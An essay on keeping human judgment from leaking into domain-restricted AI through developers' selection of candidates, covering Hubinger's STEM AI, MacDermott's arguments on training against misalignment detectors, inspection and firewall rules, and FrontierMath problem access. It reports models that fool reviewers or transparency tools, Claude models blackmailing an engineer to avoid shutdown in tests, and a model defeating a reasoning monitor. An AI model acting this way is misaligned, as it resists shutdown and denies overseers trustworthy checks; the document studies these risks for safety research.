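# Limiting the influence of human judgment in the development of domain-restricted AI

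## How human judgment enters an AI trained without human data

Domain-restricted AI learns only from a bounded subject, such as mathematics, physics or a simulated game, and sees little or no data about people. By contrast, a large language model learns from an enormous body of human writing, and developers then adjust it using ratings of its answers. In the process, it learns what people believe, what they like to hear and which mistakes they tend to miss. A human model is any learned knowledge that lets an AI predict what people think, approve of or do. Some researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, would like at least some powerful systems to have as little of this knowledge as possible, because a system that knows nothing about people has little to deceive them with. Evan Hubinger's STEM AI proposal, which would confine a system to science and engineering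 problems, is one such approach.

The developers of such a system still build many versions, or candidates, and look at how each one performs before keeping, repairing or discarding it. Each decision depends on someone's opinion of what a good result looks like, so human judgment can reach the finished system even if the training data contains only equations. This second route is the selection channel, and the information about human judgment that passes through it is leakage. Developers could narrow or monitor the channel by deciding in advance how to score candidates, restricting access to test results, limiting who may look at a candidate, and recording every choice. No laboratory appears to use all four measures together on a domain-restricted system. Most of the evidence about them comes from language models and from other sciences, and it only partly applies here.

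### Why avoid human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the case for AI that works without such models. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work. Human values are hard to write down, so most safety research had tried to have systems learn them from what people say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant did not want that research to stop, but they wanted engineers to put more effort into approaches that work without human models, and they found almost no engineers doing so.

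Their first worry is that a human model captures the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting what they want, such as approval or a quick look by a busy expert, rather than what they actually want on reflection. A system that works hard to satisfy those procedures may no longer give people what they want. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

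Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about bugs. If a programmer gets the sign of an objective wrong, the system pursues the reverse of what it should. The result is probably useless if the objective concerns abstract puzzles, but it could be horrible if the objective concerns human preferences. A system that models people well would also need little change to manipulate them, and outsiders could threaten a system that holds an accurate copy of human values with harm to what people value. The remaining reasons are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system built to predict goal-directed creatures might come to contain one, though Kumar and Garrabrant thought the added risk of this last possibility was small.

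They acknowledged that it is not obvious how a superb theorem prover would lead to a better world, and that human cognition may be the best template for many tasks. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, has objected that avoiding human models sacrifices too much performance. The separation from human judgment is also never complete, because even a puzzle carries traces of its designer. An AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to form a human model than one that learns from human text and video, but it could still form one.

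### The transit system

One example of the worry about approval involves developers who have built an AGI and want it to design a new city's mass transit system. They are fairly confident, but not certain, that they have solved the safety problems. They run the AGI in an isolated sandbox on data for an imaginary city and examine its designs. Then they try stranger imaginary cities to see how it handles unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other support. Should the developers now give the AGI the real city's data and build what it proposes?

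Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends a good deal on whether the system has a human model. The developers can assess a transit design only by their own judgment. If the system knows about tunnels and timetables but nothing about its reviewers, a design that looks good to them most likely looks good because it is good. If the system also knows what reviewers approve of, the design may instead look good because it suits the reviewers rather than the city. The developers should expect this wherever a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.

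By Bayes' rule, the odds that an approved design is good equal the odds before review, multiplied by the rate at which reviewers approve good designs and divided by the rate at which they approve bad ones. If reviewers approve every good design and a quarter of the bad ones, approval multiplies the odds by four. If the system then refines its bad designs to appeal to the reviewers until nine in ten are approved, approval multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and the developers learn almost nothing from the review.

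The system needs an independent audit, a check whose standards played no part in training or selecting it. Human judgment can fully serve as that check if the AI has no model of humans, but only partly if it has one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of adjusting a model with a reward that stands in for human approval. The study compared an imperfect reward of this kind with an "oracle" reward that tracked whether the answer was correct, and had people judge a sample of 160 questions. Under the oracle reward, correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. People's approval of wrong answers also increased much less than under the imperfect reward. The persuasion therefore came largely from what the reward targeted, as the transit argument would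 predict. However, all the models had already been trained on plenty of human text, and the experiment varied only the reward, so it cannot show what a model without such text would do. On the question-answering task, the oracle-trained model gave unconvincing explanations, since it had not been rewarded for good ones, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. A system that is not trained to win its reviewers' approval may therefore be right in ways they fail to recognise.

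### The outer loop

Kumar and Garrabrant point out that leaving out the human model does not fully remove the influence of human judgment. If the sandbox produces a weird or flawed transit design and the reviewers notice, they will reject it, try to debug the system that made it, and check what the new version produces. Over several rounds, this process favors designs that reviewers do not object to, including some that fool them. This cycle of testing candidates and then keeping, changing or discarding them is an outer loop around the inner loop of training, and it exerts its own selection pressure.

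They hold that the outer-loop pressure is weaker and so less worrying. A human model puts the push toward approval inside training, which may adjust a network millions of times, whereas reviewers may pass judgment a few dozen times. They compare the human model to a stack of past exam papers. A student who learns the material and then sits the test gets a meaningful score, but the score of a student who studies past papers becomes a worse measure of how well they know the material as it rises. In this analogy, a candidate that fails review and is repaired and resubmitted resembles a student resitting the exam, who has learned a little about the examiner, but far less than the past papers would have taught.

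A second reason is that the two loops search differently. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned AI, one that pursues the aims its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every system that fails and tries another idea, a system that finally passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, by Bayes' rule. If the developer instead builds the test into training, the chance probably stays near 10%, because training makes small changes in whatever direction improves the score, and the passing system nearest to a misaligned one that fails is usually also misaligned. MacDermott compares this to two ways of looking for a French speaker. Alice stops passers-by until one can translate a sentence into French,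 and she finds a French speaker. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and a prize of a million pounds, which lets someone who speaks no French look up the translation on a phone.

Similar arithmetic applies to the transit designs. Suppose developers make 100 builds of the system. Twenty are good, 60 have flaws that any reviewer would see, and 20 have flaws that reviewers miss. The reviewers reject the 60.

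| | Before review | After rejecting visible flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Visibly flawed | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0 of 40 |
| Flawed in ways reviewers miss | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Review makes a randomly chosen build two and a half times as likely to be sound, but it also raises the share of builds with hidden flaws by the same factor. Three in four bad builds had flaws that reviewers could detect, and review removes those, so all the bad builds that remain have hidden flaws.

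Rejecting failed builds leaves the ratio of good builds to those with hidden flaws at one to one, but repairing them can change it. Suppose the developers work on each of the 60 failed builds until the reviewers stop objecting, and a third of the repairs fix the fault while the rest only hide it. They end up with 40 good builds and 60 with hidden flaws, which is worse than the even split that rejection gives. Repair beats rejection only if more than half of the repairs are genuine. Developers still have a strong motive to repair. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, supposes that an organisation might accept discarding only a few runs if each cost $10 billion. The reply also shows that building a test into training can be the better choice if it raises the share of good systems by more than it weakens the test.

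### When the weaker pressure is strong enough

The claim that the outer loop is gentle assumes that its decisions are few and crude, but in practice they may be numerous and precise. MacDermott concedes that developers use the scores of earlier attempts to choose what to try next, rather than drawing training ideas at random. This improves the search but also makes it possible to overfit by finding candidates that suit the test in particular. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which traits survive AI development, describes how developers who keep seeing bad behaviour in an evaluation may end up training on something close to that evaluation. The outer loop has then fed the inner one, and Kumar and Garrabrant's reason for calling the outer loop weak no longer applies.

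Anthropic's earlier Claude models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the failed test and trained on well-behaved responses. A first version of this data reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%, and a version with better-reasoned responses reduced it to about 3%. Yet training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misalignment on held-out automated audits. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the model for advice, did as well on the test and better on the wider assessment. The test results alone could not show that the first approach had largely hidden the flaw, while the second seems to have addressed its cause. Claude is trained on a large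 amount of human data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a domain-restricted system, but the same problem can arise whenever a developer responds to a failed test by training on similar cases.

Heavy iteration on a score can still yield real improvement when the score is broad and there are few shortcuts to raising it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents act as the developer, proposing training methods and data to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once, across ten kinds of failure. The best methods also held up on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn behavioural audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But this automation reduces the effort needed for outer-loop decisions, so they could become as frequent as anyone likes.

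*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses a simulated population to explore how much the frequency and force of selection matter compared with the quality of the test. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one score for how well it does on the test and another for how much good it does in the world. Models that test well leave more copies in the next generation. In the simplest version, stronger selection mainly made the population settle sooner. The final share of deceptive beliefs, which test well but do harm, was between 19% and 21% however strong the selection. The correlation between test score and true value mattered far more. With no correlation, about 35% of the final beliefs were deceptive, and with a perfect correlation none were. In a version with three clusters of beliefs, a deceptive cluster that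 supplied 10% of the initial beliefs led to a final deceptive share of about 32%, though the two percentages are not quite comparable because some beliefs from the neutral cluster also test well and do harm. Deception fell significantly only when Eicher combined improving evaluators, changing tests and random mutation.

The study did not train a neural network, and its "beliefs" are pairs of numbers. Still, it suggests that a weak outer loop may do little more than delay the outcome. If reviewers have a stable blind spot, gentle selection could eventually produce the same result as harsh selection.

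Cutting the outer loop altogether would also be a mistake, because developers' tests often catch traits that training rewards, as *The behavioral selection model* points out. One example is a habit of chasing a high score by harmful means. The flaws most likely to survive inspection are those of a system that aims to be deployed and behaves accordingly. Such behavior requires some understanding of the system's own situation and of the people in charge, which a domain-restricted system should lack. Its hidden flaws would be accidental, like those in the 100 builds, but a blind spot in the inspection would let them through just as easily.

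### Two harms

Leakage can do two kinds of damage. The system may acquire information about people, which it could in principle use, or the audit may lose its independence, so that approval stops being evidence. The 100 builds show that the second can happen without the first. The 20 survivors with hidden flaws existed before any reviewer looked at them, and selection didn't change them, so they contain no trace of the reviewers. But approval, which originally multiplied the odds of a good build by four, no longer changes those odds, because every survivor passes. A second panel with the same training and blind spots would approve all 40 again. This can happen even when the training data is pure. A check with different blind spots protects against it, for example a simulation of passenger flows that nobody used to choose among the builds.

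The system itself can learn about people only if something builds the reviewers' preferences into it. Repeated repairs can do this, if reviewers' objections lead developers to change the reward, the network's structure or the choice of training problems. The number and fineness of those choices limit how much information can get through, and researchers can express that limit in bits. An AI might also infer something about the people who wrote its training puzzles while the audit stays independent, as long as the audit tests for something those people never had in mind. For a system chosen from a few dozen candidates, a compromised audit looks much more likely than a system that has learned about people. With thousands of candidates and a long history of repairs, developers would have to worry about both.

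### Four measures

A preregistered automated metric is a score that a machine computes, with a formula and a pass mark that developers fix before they test any candidate. People still use judgment when they write the formula, but they can no longer apply it to individual candidates when deciding which ones pass. Kumar and Garrabrant make a related suggestion, that some safety techniques might work without human models if a "purely algorithmic, independent system" replaced the human source of feedback. They also warn that explicit specifications tend to leave out things people care about. A fixed formula will favor candidates whose flaws it misses, as consistently as a panel of reviewers would favor candidates whose flaws the reviewers miss.

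An evaluation firewall limits which evaluation results reach the people or programs that change the system. It might release only a pass or fail, an overall score without the failing cases, or nothing until development is over. Some developers already follow a related rule that covers only training data. In a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic states that no data or test scenarios from its alignment assessment went into training, and that it built no near-copies of the public tests it used. A developer could follow that rule and still choose, from several versions, the one that did best in the assessment, so a firewall has to cover that choice too. A failed final audit is the hard case, because once developers learn why the system failed and repair it, they have used the audit as feedback and need a new one.

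Inspection limits are rules on who may look at a candidate's outputs or internals, when, and what they may report. They address impressions that are never scored. A researcher who sees a transit map, finds it ugly and changes a setting has made an outer-loop decision that no metric or firewall would detect. These limits have the most serious drawback of the measures, because people also discover faults that nobody thought to test for by looking at a system. One compromise is to let inspectors look freely but report only through a narrow form, such as a yes or no on whether to halt.

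A selection ledger is a record of every candidate that developers tried, every result they saw and every choice they made because of it. It shows how much human judgment has entered through selection, though it does not reduce that amount, and so it helps readers decide how far to trust the final candidate. The reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, explains that candidates from one team share its people, ideas and mistakes, so each recorded failure should lower confidence in the next pass. Suppose a team's method is equally likely to be sound, in which case half its builds are good, or unsound, in which case none are. Reviewers approve every good build and a quarter of the bad ones. If the first build passes, it has a 57% chance of being good. If five builds fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has a 6% chance. Someone who sees only the build that passed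 would estimate 57% in both cases.

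## STEM AI: a proposal that relies on looking inside the model

Limits on inspection matter most when inspection is the main safety measure, as it is in STEM AI. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the design. Developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They use transparency tools, which are methods for reading a neural network's internal activity, to make sure that the model "isn't thinking about anything outside of its sandbox", meaning the set of technical problems. Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the case against human models from Kumar and Garrabrant.

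### What the inspectors would look for

Hubinger does not think that restricting the data would be enough to make such a system safe. He judges each design partly by whether people would like a model that perfectly pursued its training objective, and for STEM AI they probably would not. The best possible solver of technical problems would benefit from more computers, more energy and freedom from interruption, and pursuing these would bring it into conflict with people. The hope is that training will instead produce a model whose computations deal only with proteins or proofs, and which therefore contains nothing about the operators it might resist.

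Hubinger points out a gap in this reasoning. A model could stay within its sandbox and still build another model that does not. For instance, if developers asked it for a better way to predict how proteins fold, it might produce a learning program that picks up facts about the laboratory from the data people later feed it. Hubinger sees two possible remedies. Developers could rule out mesa-optimisation, in which the trained network runs its own internal search for ways to reach a goal. Or they could allow such a search only if it is myopic, so that the network scores an output against a fixed standard and ignores what the output will later cause. Hubinger hopes that either condition would be easier to enforce without human models, since a network that learns to represent agents such as people is more likely to become an agent itself.

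So inspectors would have to look for signs that the model represents the outside world, and for internal search that looks far ahead. Identifying either takes human judgment. In a network trained on chemistry, for example, somebody has to decide whether a pattern of activity represents a reaction time or the clock on the laboratory's computer, and whether representing the clock would be bad enough to reject the network.

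Hubinger does not specify when in STEM AI's development this check should happen, but discusses the timing for another of the eleven designs. Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, has compared checking a finished model to a "mulligan", a free second shot in golf, because developers who find something wrong can throw the model away and start over. Hubinger thinks this could plausibly catch a model that has learned a crude stand-in for the intended goal. It would probably miss a deceptive model that was trying to fool the tools, and developers would likely need to build the check into training to prevent deception.

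Both choices let human judgment influence the model. The mulligan is outer-loop selection, with the inspectors' idea of a safe network as the standard. A check inside training applies the same standard far more often, and so gives up most of what the restricted data was meant to achieve. The mulligan looks adequate for STEM AI if the restriction has worked, because a system that knows nothing about people or their tools cannot fool its inspectors. But whether the restriction has worked is what the inspectors are trying to establish, and if the system does model them, the mulligan is the check most likely to miss it.

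### How far restricted training has come

Developers have shown that training on generated data works for narrow tasks. The clearest case in mathematics is AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024. Its language model learned entirely from theorems and proofs that a program had generated, about 100 million of them. The model proposes points and lines to add to a diagram, and a separate program deduces what follows. Together they solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, close to the average for a gold medallist. People still chose the rules of deduction and the geometric relations that the system could express, and they tested it on problems that people had written.

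Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent example from engineering in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*. Their language model, Mini-Enedina, has 37.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it from scratch on the output of physics solvers for a single problem, the behaviour of a loaded beam under Timoshenko's theory, which accounts for shearing as well as bending. All its answers had the required structure, and its perplexity was 1.08, which means that on average it assigned a very high probability to the correct next piece of text. These figures measure how well-formed and predictable the answers are, but don't directly measure the accuracy of each calculated deflection. Leitão Filho and colleagues wanted reliability more than protection from human models, but their method is close to Hubinger's.

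They also concede that they cannot tell whether a model of this kind has learned the causal structure of its domain or only interpolates precisely between the examples it has seen, and they leave the question to future work on the insides of networks. This matters for inspection because confirming that a far larger system contains no trace of people would be much harder than answering this question about a small model of beams.

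A model restricted to one subject can still learn from human data. Leitão Filho and colleagues count PubMedBERT, a biomedical language model, as another strong case of training from scratch within one domain. But it was trained on research papers that people wrote for other people, so its training data contains information about how scientists argue and what they expect readers to accept.

The alternative is to start with ordinary text and remove the unwanted parts. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere did this for dangerous biology. They filtered the training text of several models with 6.9 billion parameters and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of it, but they could still use the information when a prompt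 contained it. Filtering out what a model could use to learn about people would be much harder. Dangerous biology is a small, recognisable part of the written record, whereas almost any sentence reveals something about the person who wrote it. Even with psychology, politics and fiction removed, a model might still get a good sense of what a mathematician finds convincing.

No developer appears to have trained a restricted system nearly as broad as Hubinger had in mind, so nobody has tried the transparency check on the kind of system it was meant for. Hubinger named the narrow usefulness of STEM AI as one of its biggest sticking points.

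### Feedback on results and feedback on process

In a recorded conversation in February 2021, Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, discussed safety methods in which people, helped by AI systems, check how another AI reaches its answers. Garrabrant suspected that such oversight brings in information about people even when the task, such as physics, contains none. This problem is similar to STEM AI's.

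Shah restated the worry in terms that Garrabrant accepted. If developers give feedback only on results, the feedback can be largely independent of people, because a predicted particle either turns up or doesn't. If they also give feedback on the process behind the results, the system will pick up a good deal of information about people, unless there is a correct standard for good reasoning that doesn't depend on human habits. Shah said that process feedback would increase the amount of human information "10x" for a physics system, but added that the number was made up. For a sales or marketing system, Shah put the increase at something like 1%, because the task already involves so much information about people. Both figures are meant only to illustrate the contrast.

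A transparency check is feedback on process. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its axioms without assessing how the system found the proof, but an inspector who looks inside the network is judging how the system found it. STEM AI therefore starts in a domain where feedback on results is unusually free of human judgment, then adds the kind of feedback that would bring in proportionally the most human information.

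How much human information reaches the network depends on what the developers do with the inspector's findings. If they only discard the networks that fail, and about one in six passes, the selection conveys at most around 2.5 bits, the information needed to pick one option in six. This is negligible beside the contents of a large network. If the inspector writes a page on what looked wrong and the developers redesign the training problems accordingly, the page could carry thousands of bits. Garrabrant was not too worried about human information leaking in through researchers who take inspiration from how people think. That seems reasonable for a few broad design decisions, but less so for a long series of corrections meant to make a network look right to the same inspectors.

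Part of the conversation also supports STEM AI. Garrabrant was pessimistic about oversight in general, but thought that twenty years of real effort might let people distinguish a model thinking about physics from one thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing a model that manipulates its overseers from one that models them for legitimate reasons, but STEM AI requires only the first distinction. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, and held that how much a system models people depends far more on its task than on the source of its feedback. On that view, a transparency check would do little harm to a system that works only on physics.

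### What discarding achieves, and what it costs

MacDermott imagines a developer who takes a mulligan whenever a candidate fails the test, discarding it and drawing another. Of every 100 candidates, 18 pass, 9 of them aligned, so the developer needs about 5.6 candidates on average to find one that passes. The published reply to MacDermott imagined a cost of $10 billion a run, which would bring the average total to about $56 billion.

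MacDermott suggests that several decent tests could together be as good as one very good test, as long as they are independent. A second test of the same quality would raise the chance from 50% to 90%, but the developer would need about 11 candidates. The gain depends heavily on independence. If half the misaligned candidates that pass the first test also pass the second, the chance is only 64%. Two transparency tools based on the same theory of what a human model looks like inside a network could easily overlap that much.

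| Candidates and tests | Chance that a passing candidate is aligned | Average number of candidates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% aligned, one test that is right 90% of the time | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% aligned, two independent tests of that quality | 90% | 11.1 |
| 10% aligned, two tests, the second missing half of what the first missed | 64% | 7.9 |
| 1% aligned, one weak test that passes 90% of aligned and 45% of misaligned candidates | 2% | 2.2 |

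The last row reflects an objection that MacDermott accepts. If aligned systems are rare and only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass is very weak evidence that a system is aligned. The first pass also comes quickly, after about two candidates, so a developer who judged progress by how soon a candidate passed would be most encouraged in the worst of the four cases.

The reply disputes the conclusion that developers should never train on a test. Training on the test might make it worthless, because every candidate would then pass, but also change how many candidates are aligned. In MacDermott's example, 50% of the candidates left after discarding failures are aligned. Training on the test, which needs only one run, does worse than this if it raises the aligned share from 10% to 40%, and better if it raises the share to 60%. MacDermott expects the share to stay near 10%. The disagreement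 is therefore about how training changes the share, which neither side measured.

According to the reply, a test is most likely to belong in training when developers apply it early. A weak model may be unable to fake a pass, and if its values then tend to persist, the early pressure could do lasting good even though a stronger model would defeat the same test. The reply also advises developers to consider guaranteeing a property by construction where possible, even though every candidate would then pass a test for it, making the test uninformative. STEM AI's restricted data is an attempt at such a guarantee. Inspectors search the model for models of humans in case the restriction works imperfectly, though the search will be redundant if it works perfectly.

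The reply also suggests using failures to find out which training methods are bad. The developer can do this without being told what was wrong with the failed systems. Suppose a developer has MacDermott's test and ten training methods, one of which always produces aligned systems while the other nine never do. If the developer redraws at random from all ten after every failure, the system that finally passes is aligned half the time. If the developer instead drops each method whose candidate fails, the figure rises to 61%. This takes about 4.4 candidates on average, with a 4% risk that all ten methods are dropped before any candidate passes.

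### When the next candidate descends from the last

MacDermott's developer starts from scratch each time, but most real developers build each version from the previous one. Eicher's simulation includes this kind of inheritance. Each "belief" in the simulated population has one score on the test and another for its true value. In the simplest version, each test question activates a small random set of beliefs, and a model's result is the average test score of the activated beliefs. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

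If the two scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected share of deceptive beliefs (those that test well but do harm) before selection is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π. With no correlation, the test carries no information about true value, and this share is 25%. Selection then made matters worse, raising the share to about 35%, because it removes beliefs that test badly and half of those that remain are harmful.

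In the versions without mutation, models can only inherit what their parents had, so selection soon runs out of variation to act on. Eicher then let a child swap some of its inherited beliefs for others from the general pool. Under the strongest selection, the average test score rose from 0.70 to 0.96. True value did not rise with it, and with mutation it was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection (−0.083 against −0.058). Mutation here is random, whereas developers repair models on purpose, but the result fits the earlier arithmetic about repairs. Scores have much more room to rise without any real improvement once developers can alter failed candidates as well as discard them.

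Eicher also tried the remedies one at a time. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value by 0.06. Gradually improving the evaluators reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores, which a company competing on scores would dislike. Combining both measures with mutation reduced the share by 8.7 points and left scores roughly unchanged. Updating the test therefore did not remove the need for better judgment about what to test. For STEM AI, this would mean that new inspection rules help little unless the transparency tools also improve.

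The word "deceptive" is too strong for this simulation, because nothing in it has intentions, the beliefs do not affect one another, and their values mostly stay fixed from the start. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines the same question in actual models. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research on a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, the inner loop. A similar measurement for the outer loop would require developers to record which candidates they discarded and why.

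### Using a check without training on it

Developers can act on what a check finds without making the check part of training. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes Google's safety report on its language model of that name. In the report, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google wants the written reasoning to stay useful for monitoring.

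MacDermott's argument suggests why such a rule is sensible. If a model takes a shortcut and mentions it, and developers penalise the mention, the smallest change that avoids the penalty is to stop mentioning it. This can happen even if the model has no understanding of its overseers, because training strengthens whatever lowers the penalty. The same risk would therefore apply to a STEM AI, even one that did not reason in words. If developers penalised every detectable sign of a human model inside a network, training might move the information to where the tools cannot detect it. The mulligan carries less of this risk, because developers use it only to choose between finished models.

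Google uses what its monitors find to harden its training environments. If a monitor catches a model exploiting a badly written test, for example, engineers can correct the test before they train on it again. This seems better than penalising the confession, because it removes the reward for the shortcut itself. But it is still an outer loop, in which engineers correct the faults that monitors reveal and leave the rest in place. Over many rounds, the remaining faults will increasingly be ones that the monitors miss.

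thezvi thinks that practices like Google's have not yet put enough pressure on models to spoil this kind of monitoring, but lists indirect pressure as one possible reason why it is getting harder. Argon can often defeat a monitor of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although its performance on hard tasks then suffers.

### Three ways to limit inspection

Developers of a STEM AI could keep the transparency check and still control what information comes out of it. For example, an inspector might find that a candidate trained only on chemistry tracks the time of day at the laboratory, which it picked up from the order of the training files.

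With full access, the developers see this for themselves. They can trace the fault to the files, shuffle them and train again, which is a real repair. But they might instead adjust the network until the tool no longer finds the pattern, and believe they had made the same repair. Hubinger's account of the mulligan allows both, since developers may either fix their approach or look for a new one after a failed check.

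With stop-only reports, the inspector sees everything but tells the builders only whether to halt, without mentioning clocks or files. Each report then carries at most one bit, so the builders cannot tailor a repair to the tool. But the next candidate will probably learn from the same badly ordered files and fail for the same reason, which may be tolerable for a small network but ruinous when each run costs billions of dollars. Builders can also gradually learn what the inspector will reject by trying many small variations, so the rule needs a cap on the number of attempts.

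If a separate team inspects the model, the builders no longer form unscored impressions of it, like the researcher who dislikes the look of a transit map. The team also has less reason to want a particular candidate to pass. But if it sends the builders a detailed report, most of the information still reaches them. The team may also understand the system less well than the builders do, or share their tools and blind spots. Apollo Research has announced a pilot towards embedded evaluations with OpenAI, and outside evaluators who work that closely with a developer would need particularly clear rules about what they may pass on.

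| | What the builders learn | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Everything the tools reveal | Their ability to find and fix causes | Repairs may only hide the fault |
| Stop-only reports | Whether to halt | The value of the check for the next candidate | The same fault can recur unexplained |
| Separate team | Whatever the team may report | The check from the builders' own hopes and impressions | Less knowledge of the system |

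The second and third limits work well together. A separate team could write full reports and seal them until the project ends, telling the builders only to continue or stop until then. Some physicists similarly seal a result until they have settled on their analysis. This arrangement would need an exception for urgent dangers, such as a system that has gained access to an outside network. After using the exception, the team could no longer treat the check that revealed the danger as independent for later candidates.

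Developers could also vary the limit according to how much harm a mistake could do. They could have full access to small, disposable networks and use them to learn which training methods leave traces of people and which tools detect those traces. For the large system, they would then freeze the method and the tools, and hand the inspection to a team that can only stop the system. The weak point is the increase in size, because a tool that reliably finds a clock in a small network may miss it in one a thousand times larger, and under a stop-only rule the builders would learn nothing that might make them suspect the miss.

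## FrontierMath: withholding test problems from developers

An evaluation firewall is easiest to study when a computer can mark the answers, because nobody has to judge each result before deciding who may see it. FrontierMath is a test of several hundred difficult, unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures progress in AI. The models tested on it were trained on enormous amounts of human text, so none is domain-restricted. But a system trained only on mathematics would probably be given a similar test. Epoch had to decide who may see the problems, who may see the solutions, and what a developer learns from the results.

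### Who could see the problems

OpenAI paid for the core of the test and owns it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025), OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and had the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still finishing. OpenAI would get those 50 problems without their solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. This let OpenAI, but not its competitors, read most of the test in advance.

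Epoch was slow to explain this. Its contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch then named its sponsor, but did not say until January who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying for their work, although the contract would have let Epoch tell them so.

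In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch said that it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that the problems would not be used in training. A researcher at OpenAI said that the company had not used FrontierMath at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders could not check either assurance, but the second matters more for the selection channel because it also covers the choice between versions.

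The holdout would have offered a partial check, but it was not ready. Someone at Epoch had spoken of it as if it existed before the project's leader, Elliot Glazer, said that the team was still working on it. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the messaging muddled. He had wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, and he objected that OpenAI would still see the text of the held-out problems. This is a good objection, because a company that has a problem but no solution can pay a mathematician to solve it, or write similar problems and train on those.

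Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. It also built a stronger firewall for Tier 4, a later set of 50 research-level problems. (Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student.) Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact division for the problems that Epoch has not made public:

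| | Private problems | OpenAI has problem and solution | OpenAI has the problem only | OpenAI has neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

The 20 problems in the last column meet Romer's objection, but Epoch has to send them to OpenAI's computers to test an OpenAI model, so the firewall also depends on OpenAI not keeping or reading them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch avoided this with a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by running it on another firm's machines "for data security". Epoch cannot do this with a model that only its developer can run. A laboratory testing its own domain-restricted system could instead give the evaluators a copy of the system, so that the problems never leave the evaluators' building.

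### Scores on shared and held-out problems

If OpenAI's access to some of the problems helped its models, they should do better on those problems than on the ones it lacks. Epoch has published this comparison for three OpenAI models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5 Pro, which combine two runs, and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives those for GPT-5.2 Pro.

| Model | Problems | Solved, shared with OpenAI | Solved, held out |
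|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never received. Epoch reasonably saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results, but the most likely reason for such a large gap is that the 20 held-out problems are easier, which could mask a modest benefit from access. Epoch could check this by comparing scores on the same two sets of problems for a company without access, such as Anthropic. If Anthropic's models also did about twice as well on the held-out problems, difficulty would explain the gap, and only a difference between the two companies' gaps would suggest that access helped.

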